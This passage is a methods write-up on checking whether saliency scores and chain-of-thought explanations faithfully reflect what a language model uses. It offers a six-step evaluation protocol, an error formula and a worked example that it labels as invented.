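Researchers can check a test of faithfulness on cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for written explanations. They edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, then tested whether metrics could tell them apart. All the metrics, including those designed for chain-of-thought reasoning, often failed to beat a random baseline across fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning.

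Saliency scores are a different kind of explanation, so the tests above may still work for them, but this result is a reason to try the tests first on cases where we know what the model used. The two-part classifier is one such case, because its second part certainly can't use a word it never sees. For chain-of-thought outputs, researchers could train a small model to copy its answer either from the question or from the reasoning, then check whether the exchange and deletion tests identify which one it used.

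### A protocol for sampled answers

The following order puts the cheap checks first:

1. **Fix the target.** Choose the answer token and the foil in advance, and score them after every sampled text, whatever the model answered. Under standard prompting, vary the lead-in.
2. **Group by answer.** Report the spread within and between groups. With the target fixed, a gap between the groups shows that texts leading to different answers also give the question different influence.
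3. **Normalise.** Report the average score, the raw spread, the coefficient of variation and the rank correlation for all the question tokens. Labels chosen by people may miss the words that the model used.
4. **Compare with a randomised model.** Score the same stored texts, and compare both the rankings and the stability.
5. **Test by deletion.** Replace high-scoring and random words with the reasoning fixed, and check whether runs with higher scores show larger effects. Then let the model write new reasoning to measure the total influence.
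6. **Treat questions as the unit of uncertainty.** Compute one difference between the prompting styles per question, and base the confidence interval on those differences.

The last step matters because 20 runs of one question share the same words and the same difficulties. Suppose the true difference between prompting styles has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ across questions, and sampling adds a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$ per run. For $Q$ questions with $R$ runs each, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

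$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{QR}}$$

With $\sigma_q=0.2$ and $\sigma_r=0.4$, 1,000 runs split evenly across five questions give a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.03 across 50 questions.

In this invented result, a model answers 50 coin-flip questions, with 20 texts per question under each prompting style. The scores are contrastive L1 norms, and the numbers are averages over questions.

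| Measure | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation across texts | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rank correlation between texts | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with the randomised model | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Fall in the logit difference after replacing the top word, minus the fall for a random word | 1.5 | 0.1 |

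Under chain-of-thought prompting, the standard deviation falls by 76%, so a plot of the raw scores would look like the 2023 result, with clusters about four times tighter. But the average score falls by 80%, so the spread relative to the average doesn't shrink. If the coefficient of variation differs by 0.05 across the 50 questions, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.12, the data don't show a clear change in either direction.

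In the other rows, replacing the top word hardly affects the answer while the reasoning stays fixed, which may be why the scores are small. Suppose the share of runs with the original answer falls from 85% to 20% when the model writes new reasoning after the replacement. The word then has a large effect on the answer, but mostly by changing the reasoning. The ranking of the remaining direct scores also resembles the randomised model's ranking, so it would be unwise to read much into which word comes first.

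Evidence that the model uses "flips" steadily might include a fall in the coefficient of variation from 0.25 to 0.10, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero, and rankings that have almost no correlation with those of the randomised model. Replacing "flips" would also lower the logit difference by about 1.2 after nearly every reasoning text, and the score would be smaller for the few texts where the effect was smaller.
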